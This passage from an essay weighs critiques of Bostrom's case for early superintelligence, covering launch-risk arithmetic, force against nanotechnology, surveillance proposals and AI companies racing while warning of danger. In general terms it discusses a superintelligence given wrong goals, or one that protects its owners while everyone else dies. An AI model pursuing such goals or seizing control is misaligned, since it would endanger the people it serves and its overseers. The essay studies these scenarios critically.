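Another objection on LessWrong starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A hundred people with 40 years left each have 4,000 years in total. If a launch killed 97 of them and gave the other three 1,400 years each, the total would rise to 4,200. The simple model therefore favours killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest can live longer.

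Most people would find that appalling. The commenter argued that a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is worse, because in the first case the three survivors could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The later models add some of the factors it omits, such as diminishing returns, but he says even the most elaborate is schematic. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good. A lottery with a few long-lived winners would also produce a very unequal result, which some people would count against it.

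His answer about the 97 per cent is fair, but lower risks raise the same difficulty. The commenter calculated that if the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, Bostrom's first timing model favours launching when the risk is still 32 per cent. Life expectancy would then be 774 years. In a world of 8 billion people, a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone means more than 2.5 billion expected deaths.

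The models also treat immediate death as the worst result, but several commenters feared lasting servitude or torture more. If half of all failed launches left everyone alive for 1,400 years in lives as bad as present lives are good, the simple threshold would fall from 97 to 65 per cent. Bostrom recognised in 2002 that a shriek could be worse than worthless, but the 2026 calculations give no outcome a negative value.

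Other commenters asked why the paper ignored cryonics, which Bostrom had mentioned in his eighty-year aside. If preserved people had a good chance of revival, they could die before the launch and still benefit from it. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He thought that existing preservation methods might work but that hardly anyone uses them.

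## Whether the special treatment of the singularity is inconsistent

Transhumanists who say that superintelligence could protect humanity, or save people now alive from ageing, rarely make similar allowances for other technologies that might kill everyone. Critics often call this inconsistent. Strictly, beliefs are inconsistent only if they cannot all be true. Someone who opposes nuclear power but accepts coal may be wrong about how many people each kills, or may care more about radioactive waste than about the climate. Better figures would correct the mistake about deaths but wouldn't settle how much the waste matters. Complaints about the treatment of the singularity likewise need to be sorted into contradictions, factual mistakes and differences in values.

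### Force against nanotechnology, haste for superintelligence

In the same paper in which he recommended getting superintelligence early, Bostrom described a case in which states may attack another state to control a technology. In this case, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision. Dangerous nanobots are much easier to build than a defence against them, plans for them may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom thinks somebody would sooner or later release a nanobot that destroyed the biosphere, so the only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until defences were in place.

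He hopes most states would accept thorough monitoring and temporary limits on the use of assemblers. They would put pressure on any state that refused, and use force if persuasion failed. Going ahead without enough regulation would itself count as aggression, because it would endanger the world more than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions". Any attack should be no bigger than necessary, and he suggests compensating the people of the offending country, many of whom would bear little or no blame.

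His advice on superintelligence is very different:

| | Advanced nanotechnology | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| How everyone might die | Someone releases nanobots that copy themselves | Its makers give it the wrong goals |
| Preferred timing | Defences in place before many states can build weapons | Early |
| Controls | Temporary limits on use, with thorough monitoring | None proposed |
| Last resort | Force against states that refuse the controls | None proposed |
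| Help with other risks | Little help with superintelligence, except by making uploading easier | Advice on policy and faster progress on defences |

A critic can show a contradiction only if Bostrom holds a general principle, such as that states should restrict any technology that could kill everyone until they have a defence against it. He would then have to support restricting superintelligence, which he says could kill everyone. But he never states the principle that broadly. He defends force only in an extreme case where doing nothing would probably lead to disaster, and in 2002 he did not say that doing nothing about superintelligence would probably lead to disaster.

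Bostrom also doesn't propose banning nanotechnology. The laboratory with the first assembler may keep it, and the danger comes from the people who get one later. With superintelligence, the danger may begin with the first machine, because even a responsible team could give it the wrong goals by mistake. This difference seems to be a reason to regulate superintelligence earlier than nanotechnology, the opposite of what his advice suggests.

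He treats superintelligence more favourably because he thinks it would help with other risks. That is a good reason not to ban it forever, but a poor reason to leave it unregulated. If background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, delaying launch by two years for inspections would lower the chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points. The inspections would be worth it if they cut the chance of a disastrous launch from 10 per cent to below about 9.8. The benefits also depend on the machine working, so they are a reason to inspect it quickly rather than skip the inspections, just as we would still run a trial of a vaccine that might save millions of lives.

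Bostrom's two pieces of advice don't contradict each other, since states could regulate the first superintelligence strictly and still get it fairly early. But he doesn't support his assumption that its benefits make similar precautions unnecessary. Yudkowsky later dropped that assumption. He thought disaster from AI almost certain, and in his 2023 article for *Time* he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which is close to what Bostrom had said about nanotechnology.

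But extending the use of force to AI isn't obviously an improvement. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that fear of extinction gives governments a perfect excuse to take emergency powers, and that such powers often outlast the emergency. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity.

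Suppose a strike on a laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that ends civilisation. The strike might be worth the risk if the laboratory's project is 90 per cent likely to kill everyone, but not if the chance is only 1 per cent. Bostrom's requirement of a high probability therefore matters, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about whether it meets the requirement.

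### Progress and the growing list of dangers

In 2009, Torres was still a transhumanist but thought the movement's own lists of disasters undermined its belief in progress. Anthropologists had found that people before farming lived relatively healthy, equal and leisurely lives, so technology had not steadily made people better off. And much of what technology gets credit for is repairing the damage done by earlier technology. A device that filters toxins out of drinking water is useful, for example, but ancient people didn't need one because their water didn't contain those toxins.

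Judging by the lists of existential risks, history might be getting worse. Torres counted about one way for civilisation to end before the Second World War and about 23 in Bostrom's paper, and thought that the probability of disaster was rising too. If these trends continued, the world might reach an "existential risk singularity", after which humanity would be virtually certain to destroy itself. Torres called this idea highly speculative, and said the same of the more familiar Singularity.

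The number 23 matches the number of entries in Bostrom's four lists: eleven bangs, five crunches, four shrieks and three whimpers. But these are not 22 or 23 dangers that appeared after 1945. Four entries are "something unforeseen", one for each class. Natural disease is older than civilisation, and any hostile aliens may be older still. Nanotechnology appears twice, once for deliberate misuse and once for accidents. Bostrom could have made the list longer by dividing the entries more finely, so the number of entries doesn't measure how dangerous the world is.

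Torres recognised part of this problem in a note. An engineered virus counts as one type of risk whether one laboratory or a thousand can make it, so the danger could grow while the number of types stayed the same. The list could also grow without the danger growing, so its length is a poor measure of danger.

Comparing probabilities gives Torres better support. Cremer and Kemp report a best guess of 0 to 0.05 per cent per century for the risk of extinction from natural causes. Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century is more than 300 times as high, but it also includes disasters that leave survivors. Both figures are partly guesswork.

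A steadily rising risk could produce the near-certainty Torres had in mind. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every twenty years, humanity has less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving for 140 years, compared with about 87 per cent if the risk stays at 0.1 per cent. But Torres deliberately focused on how dangers arise and left out defences. Torres accepted that defences might grow just as fast as dangers, so a list of dangers can't show which of these futures is more likely.

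Transhumanists who think only that technology is becoming more powerful can accept these lists of existential risks, since more powerful technology can do more harm. The lists are a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that more technology reliably improves lives, or that some law of history guarantees it will. Torres was criticizing that view, but not every transhumanist holds it. Bostrom, who wrote one such list, clearly didn't think success was guaranteed.

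Torres saw no contradiction in rejecting this kind of progress and still wanting to create posthumans. People can be pessimistic about the future and still work hard to improve the odds. Torres endorsed transhumanism by ruling out the alternatives, and accepted that the outcome might be undesirable in some ways.

The reasoning is consistent, but it depends on the premise that people won't give up whole fields of technology. Torres gave little evidence for this premise and called the endorsement tentative. Torres now wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, as one might expect from someone who still worries about rising danger but no longer accepts the premise.

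James Hughes, who helped lead the World Transhumanist Association, offered a psychological explanation of why hope and dread so often go together in the movement. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, he compared expectations of the singularity with religious beliefs in a coming millennium, when a perfect world will replace the present one. People who hold such beliefs often expect both catastrophe and paradise. Hughes warned that these beliefs can make people too optimistic, too pessimistic or fatalistic, or lead them to expect that a chosen few will save everybody. He also thought the beliefs could motivate people to prevent real disasters.

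Hughes's account may explain why people find a forecast attractive, but it can't show that the forecast is false. It is probably most useful as a warning about particular claims. When Vinge says that the singularity will happen if it can, he may be right about competition between states, or he may be a fatalist. A small group that says it must build a friendly machine before anyone else does should be able to give reasons that would persuade an outsider.

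### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Cremer and Kemp found a similar fatalism in academic work on extinction. They were not complete outsiders, since Cremer was at Bostrom's own institute when the first version of their criticism appeared in 2021, and Kemp was at a similar centre in Cambridge. They call the dominant way of studying existential risk the "techno-utopian approach", and say that it combines three beliefs:

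- Posthumans could have much better lives than humans (transhumanism).
- The best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, whoever enjoys it (total utilitarianism).
- Effects on the far future should often decide what people do now (strong longtermism).

Critics argue that scholars who take this approach tend to treat new technologies as if nobody decided to develop them. If most of the danger comes from technology, it is odd that so few of these scholars ask how to stop its development.

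Cremer and Kemp give weather modification as an example of a technology that people stopped. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty prohibited hostile uses of such methods and seems to have curtailed the research. This shows that states can agree to give up a military technology, but they may have given up little, because weather modification is far less valuable than a superintelligence would be.

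Cremer and Kemp also cite Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities unless technological development stops. A ban is meant to stop one kind of development, so the conjecture can't show that the ban would fail.

Cremer and Kemp's most interesting evidence is that, by their account, scholars of existential risk are often willing to stop or delay dangerous biological research, such as gain-of-function experiments (in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study it), but are much less willing to stop AI. Cremer and Kemp suggest that this may be because the scholars want AI, rather than because AI is harder to stop, since AI, unlike gain-of-function research, is central to the techno-utopian future.

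A more innocent explanation is that virus experiments depend heavily on public money, so a government can end many of them by withdrawing its grants, while AI companies have strong commercial reasons to carry on. But Bostrom's own test is whether a ban would work, and a small virus laboratory is harder to police than a large data centre. Cremer and Kemp haven't proved that desire explains the difference in treatment, but they are right that this difference needs a better defence than it usually gets.

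However, the desire for a posthuman future doesn't always outweigh concern about the risks. Yudkowsky also hopes for such a future, yet he has called for a worldwide halt. Alexander Thomas, a critic who has written on the politics of transhumanism, claims that transhumanism cannot accept a finding that its dangers exceed its benefits. Yudkowsky is a counterexample to at least part of this claim, because he accepts that finding about building superintelligence now. In Bostrom's timing models, waiting is also the better choice if the risk is above a certain level.

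Thomas is closer to the truth about a permanent verdict against becoming posthuman. If transhumanists concluded that becoming posthuman would always be too dangerous, they would have to give up their movement's central aim. Pacifists would likewise have to give up pacifism if they concluded that some wars were justified, and this doesn't make pacifism contradictory. But the commitment becomes a problem when it is part of a definition of risk that is supposed to help people decide. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, never becoming posthuman would itself be an existential disaster, so anyone who concluded that humanity should never become posthuman would be recommending one.

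Bostrom's 2002 paper also contains two statements that contradict each other if read literally. He says humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "no matter what". But his list of crunches includes societies that permanently stop progress, and he adds that progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us". A society that stopped before anyone built a superintelligence would never have to face those dangers.

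The obvious way to fix the claim is to say that superintelligence is unavoidable in any future worth aiming at. Bostrom probably meant this, since he thought crunches were both unlikely and disastrous. But the claim then depends on his values as well as on facts about technology. Someone who could live happily in the static society has a way to avoid superintelligence that Bostrom left out.

Surveillance raises a similar difficulty. Bostrom says that some people will evade bans in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and he recommends more surveillance partly because it would help enforce regulation. In a 2019 paper he described a system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers would intervene if someone seemed about to cause a catastrophe. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objects that such proposals could inspire or help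 authoritarian governments. The proposals also weaken the case that superintelligence is inevitable, because a state that could watch every person could also watch every large data centre.

In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) replies to people who would prefer humanity to stay roughly as it is. He thinks this position is unstable because evolution will continue regardless, so people may as well try to steer it. He asks whether a society that wanted to remain human would have to ban advanced AI and space settlement, and how it would deal with a fanatic who already had weapons of mass destruction.

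The questions are fair, but they don't show that superintelligence is unavoidable. Natural evolution takes many thousands of years to change a species much, so a society could put off the decision about AI for a long time without evolution overtaking it. A fanatic with terrible weapons would also endanger a transhumanist society, perhaps more so if its technology were more powerful.

### Whose values and whose survival

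Cremer and Kemp object that the techno-utopian approach speaks for humanity but represents a small part of it. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. In another survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they argue that relying on one such view is risky when a mistake could affect everyone.

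They propose studying how humanity might go extinct separately from whether extinction would be bad and what sort of society would be good. This would be an improvement, because someone could estimate the risk from AI without first deciding whether remaining human is a disaster. But even a researcher who cared only about extinction would have a reason to treat superintelligence differently, because they would have to consider whether it could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

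They also criticise the use of expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, when the values are enormous and the probabilities are mostly guesses. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem with a story about the philosopher Pascal. A stranger who says he is a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the reward is so large that he should hand over the wallet anyway if he goes by expected value.

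The value of a posthuman future isn't a reason to rush towards superintelligence, though a wonderful enough future could, like the wizard's reward, seem to justify any gamble. A failed launch would destroy that future, so if the future is a thousand times more valuable, success and failure both matter a thousand times more. If waiting improves the odds of reaching it and little is lost in the meantime, waiting is better however valuable the future is.

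Højme (2019) makes a more philosophical criticism in *Whose Survival?*, drawing on Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. In the 1940s they argued that the Enlightenment tried to free people from myth but produced new myths, because it treated its own categories as universal and tolerated nothing outside them. Højme thinks transhumanism, which claims to continue the Enlightenment, repeats this mistake. Bostrom writes about "Earth-originating intelligent life" as if it had one set of values and one destination, and his calculations about future lives make this picture seem mathematically authoritative. Højme sees the result as a secular promise of salvation.

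This doesn't show that any of Bostrom's beliefs contradict each other. A universal category can be useful, since an asteroid that killed everyone would kill people of every culture. Højme also exaggerates when he attributes to Parfit the view that extinction is infinitely worse than losing 99.9 per cent of humanity. Parfit did not call the difference infinite when he compared the two nuclear wars.

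Højme is more convincing when he asks who would survive. He borrows the philosopher Judith Butler's idea that societies treat some lives as "ungrievable", so that losing them hardly counts as a loss. In his example, an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and humanity can survive only by sending a few spacecraft to start a colony. He expects most of the seats to go to people with money, power or connections, and points out that Cold War governments planned to save their own officials first.

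Bostrom's maxipok rule can favour saving a powerful few over saving many more people. Suppose one plan saves ten thousand powerful people, with a 90 per cent chance that their descendants will rebuild civilisation and flourish. Another saves a billion people chosen by lottery, with an 89 per cent chance. Maxipok favours the first plan. A superintelligence that protected its owners and let everyone else die might also produce an "okay" outcome, if the owners' descendants had a good enough future. Bostrom can say that maxipok is only a rule of thumb, but Højme suspects that this is a way of escaping criticism while still giving existential risk priority in practice.

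Højme also doubts that a superintelligence could settle which values matter. Bostrom has suggested letting the machine work out what people would want if they understood more, and then having people check its answer. Højme replies that the people checking it will disagree just as they do now. That is true, but they might still agree that some answers are catastrophic, and Bostrom proposed the check mainly to catch catastrophic errors.

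Ćirković defends the study of existential risk more simply, by arguing that any future people want, including the ones its critics want, requires that humanity not die out first. This seems right about extinction, and it's a good answer to anyone who thinks the subject is a distraction. It doesn't support the parts of Bostrom's definition that go beyond extinction, because a critic may want humanity to survive without wanting it to reach technological maturity.

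He also denies that posthuman successors would have to replace us. Bacteria didn't disappear when complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards have flourished alongside mammals. He therefore calls it "unsupported nonsense" to infer that AI will exterminate us merely because it is the next step in evolution.

He is right about the inference, but few people who worry about AI rely on it. Bostrom's example of the solar-system calculator, for instance, doesn't involve evolution. Bostrom also mentions an estimate that 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct. Bacteria are a reassuring example, but they are among the most successful survivors in the history of life.

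Ćirković lists supervolcanoes, engineered pandemics and runaway climate change among the realistic dangers. He is much more critical of fears about AI, so in defending the field he also argues against one of its main conclusions.

### Warning about a machine while building it

Grba observes that leading AI companies often warn about the existential dangers of artificial general intelligence while continuing to work on it. They also argue that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should have licences to build it. Grba suspects that the warnings help these firms gain privileges and avoid outside inspection. He argues that if engineers really think they are building something unsafe, people should question the engineers' ethics and their employers' motives.

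The companies usually say that somebody will build such a machine, so it had better be somebody careful. Building one is consistent with that argument, though it would contradict a claim that nobody should build one. Whether the argument is a good reason to build one depends on how the careful company affects the others.

Suppose a careless company is going to launch a superintelligence with a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A careful company, whose launch would carry only a 10 per cent risk, then enters the race with an even chance of launching first. The overall risk falls to 20 per cent. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds ten percentage points to each risk, the overall risk returns to 30 per cent. If it adds more than that, the careful company has made everyone less safe by taking part. A company can sincerely believe it is helping, but it has strong financial reasons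 to underestimate the risk that competition adds.

The same people have sometimes funded both warnings about AI and its development. Cremer and Kemp note that the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, began with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. He later founded an AI company. This could be hypocrisy or a change of mind about the best way to make AI safe, and the donation alone isn't enough to tell which.

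Mollie Gleiberman, who has studied effective altruism, objects instead to a lack of candour. In 2023 she argued that the movement had addressed two audiences from the beginning. The public and new recruits heard mostly about global poverty, while the core members, following Bostrom and Yudkowsky, concentrated on AI and existential risk. Grba describes a gradual change, in which a movement concerned with poverty and health became more interested in the far future. If Gleiberman is right, newcomers had reason to feel misled. But this strategy would be deceptive rather than contradictory, and the core members might have believed everything they said to both audiences.

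Her account also makes it less surprising that the same people warn about superintelligence and work on building it. They think it could bring a wonderful future and want it to arrive safely, which may be why they do both.

In a related argument in 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres grouped seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (roughly, the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe), Rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these ideologies to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argued that they help explain why companies treat artificial general intelligence as an obvious goal. They also argued that people who fear the technology and people who want to hurry it share a belief that it could lead to utopia.

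The shared ancestry explains quite well why the two sides know each other and use the same vocabulary, but it is less useful for judging which of them is right. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop superintelligence and Andreessen wants faster growth, and these recommendations can't both be correct. The connection with eugenics is a reason to look carefully at claims about better and worse minds, such as Bostrom's entry on "dysgenic" pressures, even though he concluded that these pressures were not much of a worry.

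Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. Engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose because they know what it should do and under what conditions. Nobody has specified what a machine that can do practically anything should do in every situation, so nobody can test it properly. This is a reason not to build such a machine, and Yudkowsky could accept it, although he and Torres disagree about nearly everything else.

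*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists Gebru among critics who doubt that existential risk from AI deserves so much attention. It adds that such objections have appeared mostly in opinion pieces, blog posts and social media, and that hardly any scholarly publications develop them systematically. One common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. That may be true of a particular newspaper or research budget, but it doesn't bear on whether the danger is real.

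Ćirković argues that the critics are themselves inconsistent. He says that the science journalist Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), dismisses superintelligent AI as a fantasy yet wants heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it. In Ćirković's view, nobody needs protection from something impossible, just as nobody needs protection from vampires.

This would be a good reply to someone who feared only superintelligence and was certain it was impossible. But trying to build superintelligence could still waste money, concentrate power or produce harmful systems that fall well short of it. A government may stop a company from selling shares in a perpetual-motion machine without believing that the machine will work. Ćirković also finds it illogical to say that people who work on existential risks are dangerous, but anyone who handles a serious danger can also cause harm.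 Firefighters can flood a building, and a government that tried to prevent extinction by bombing laboratories could start a war.
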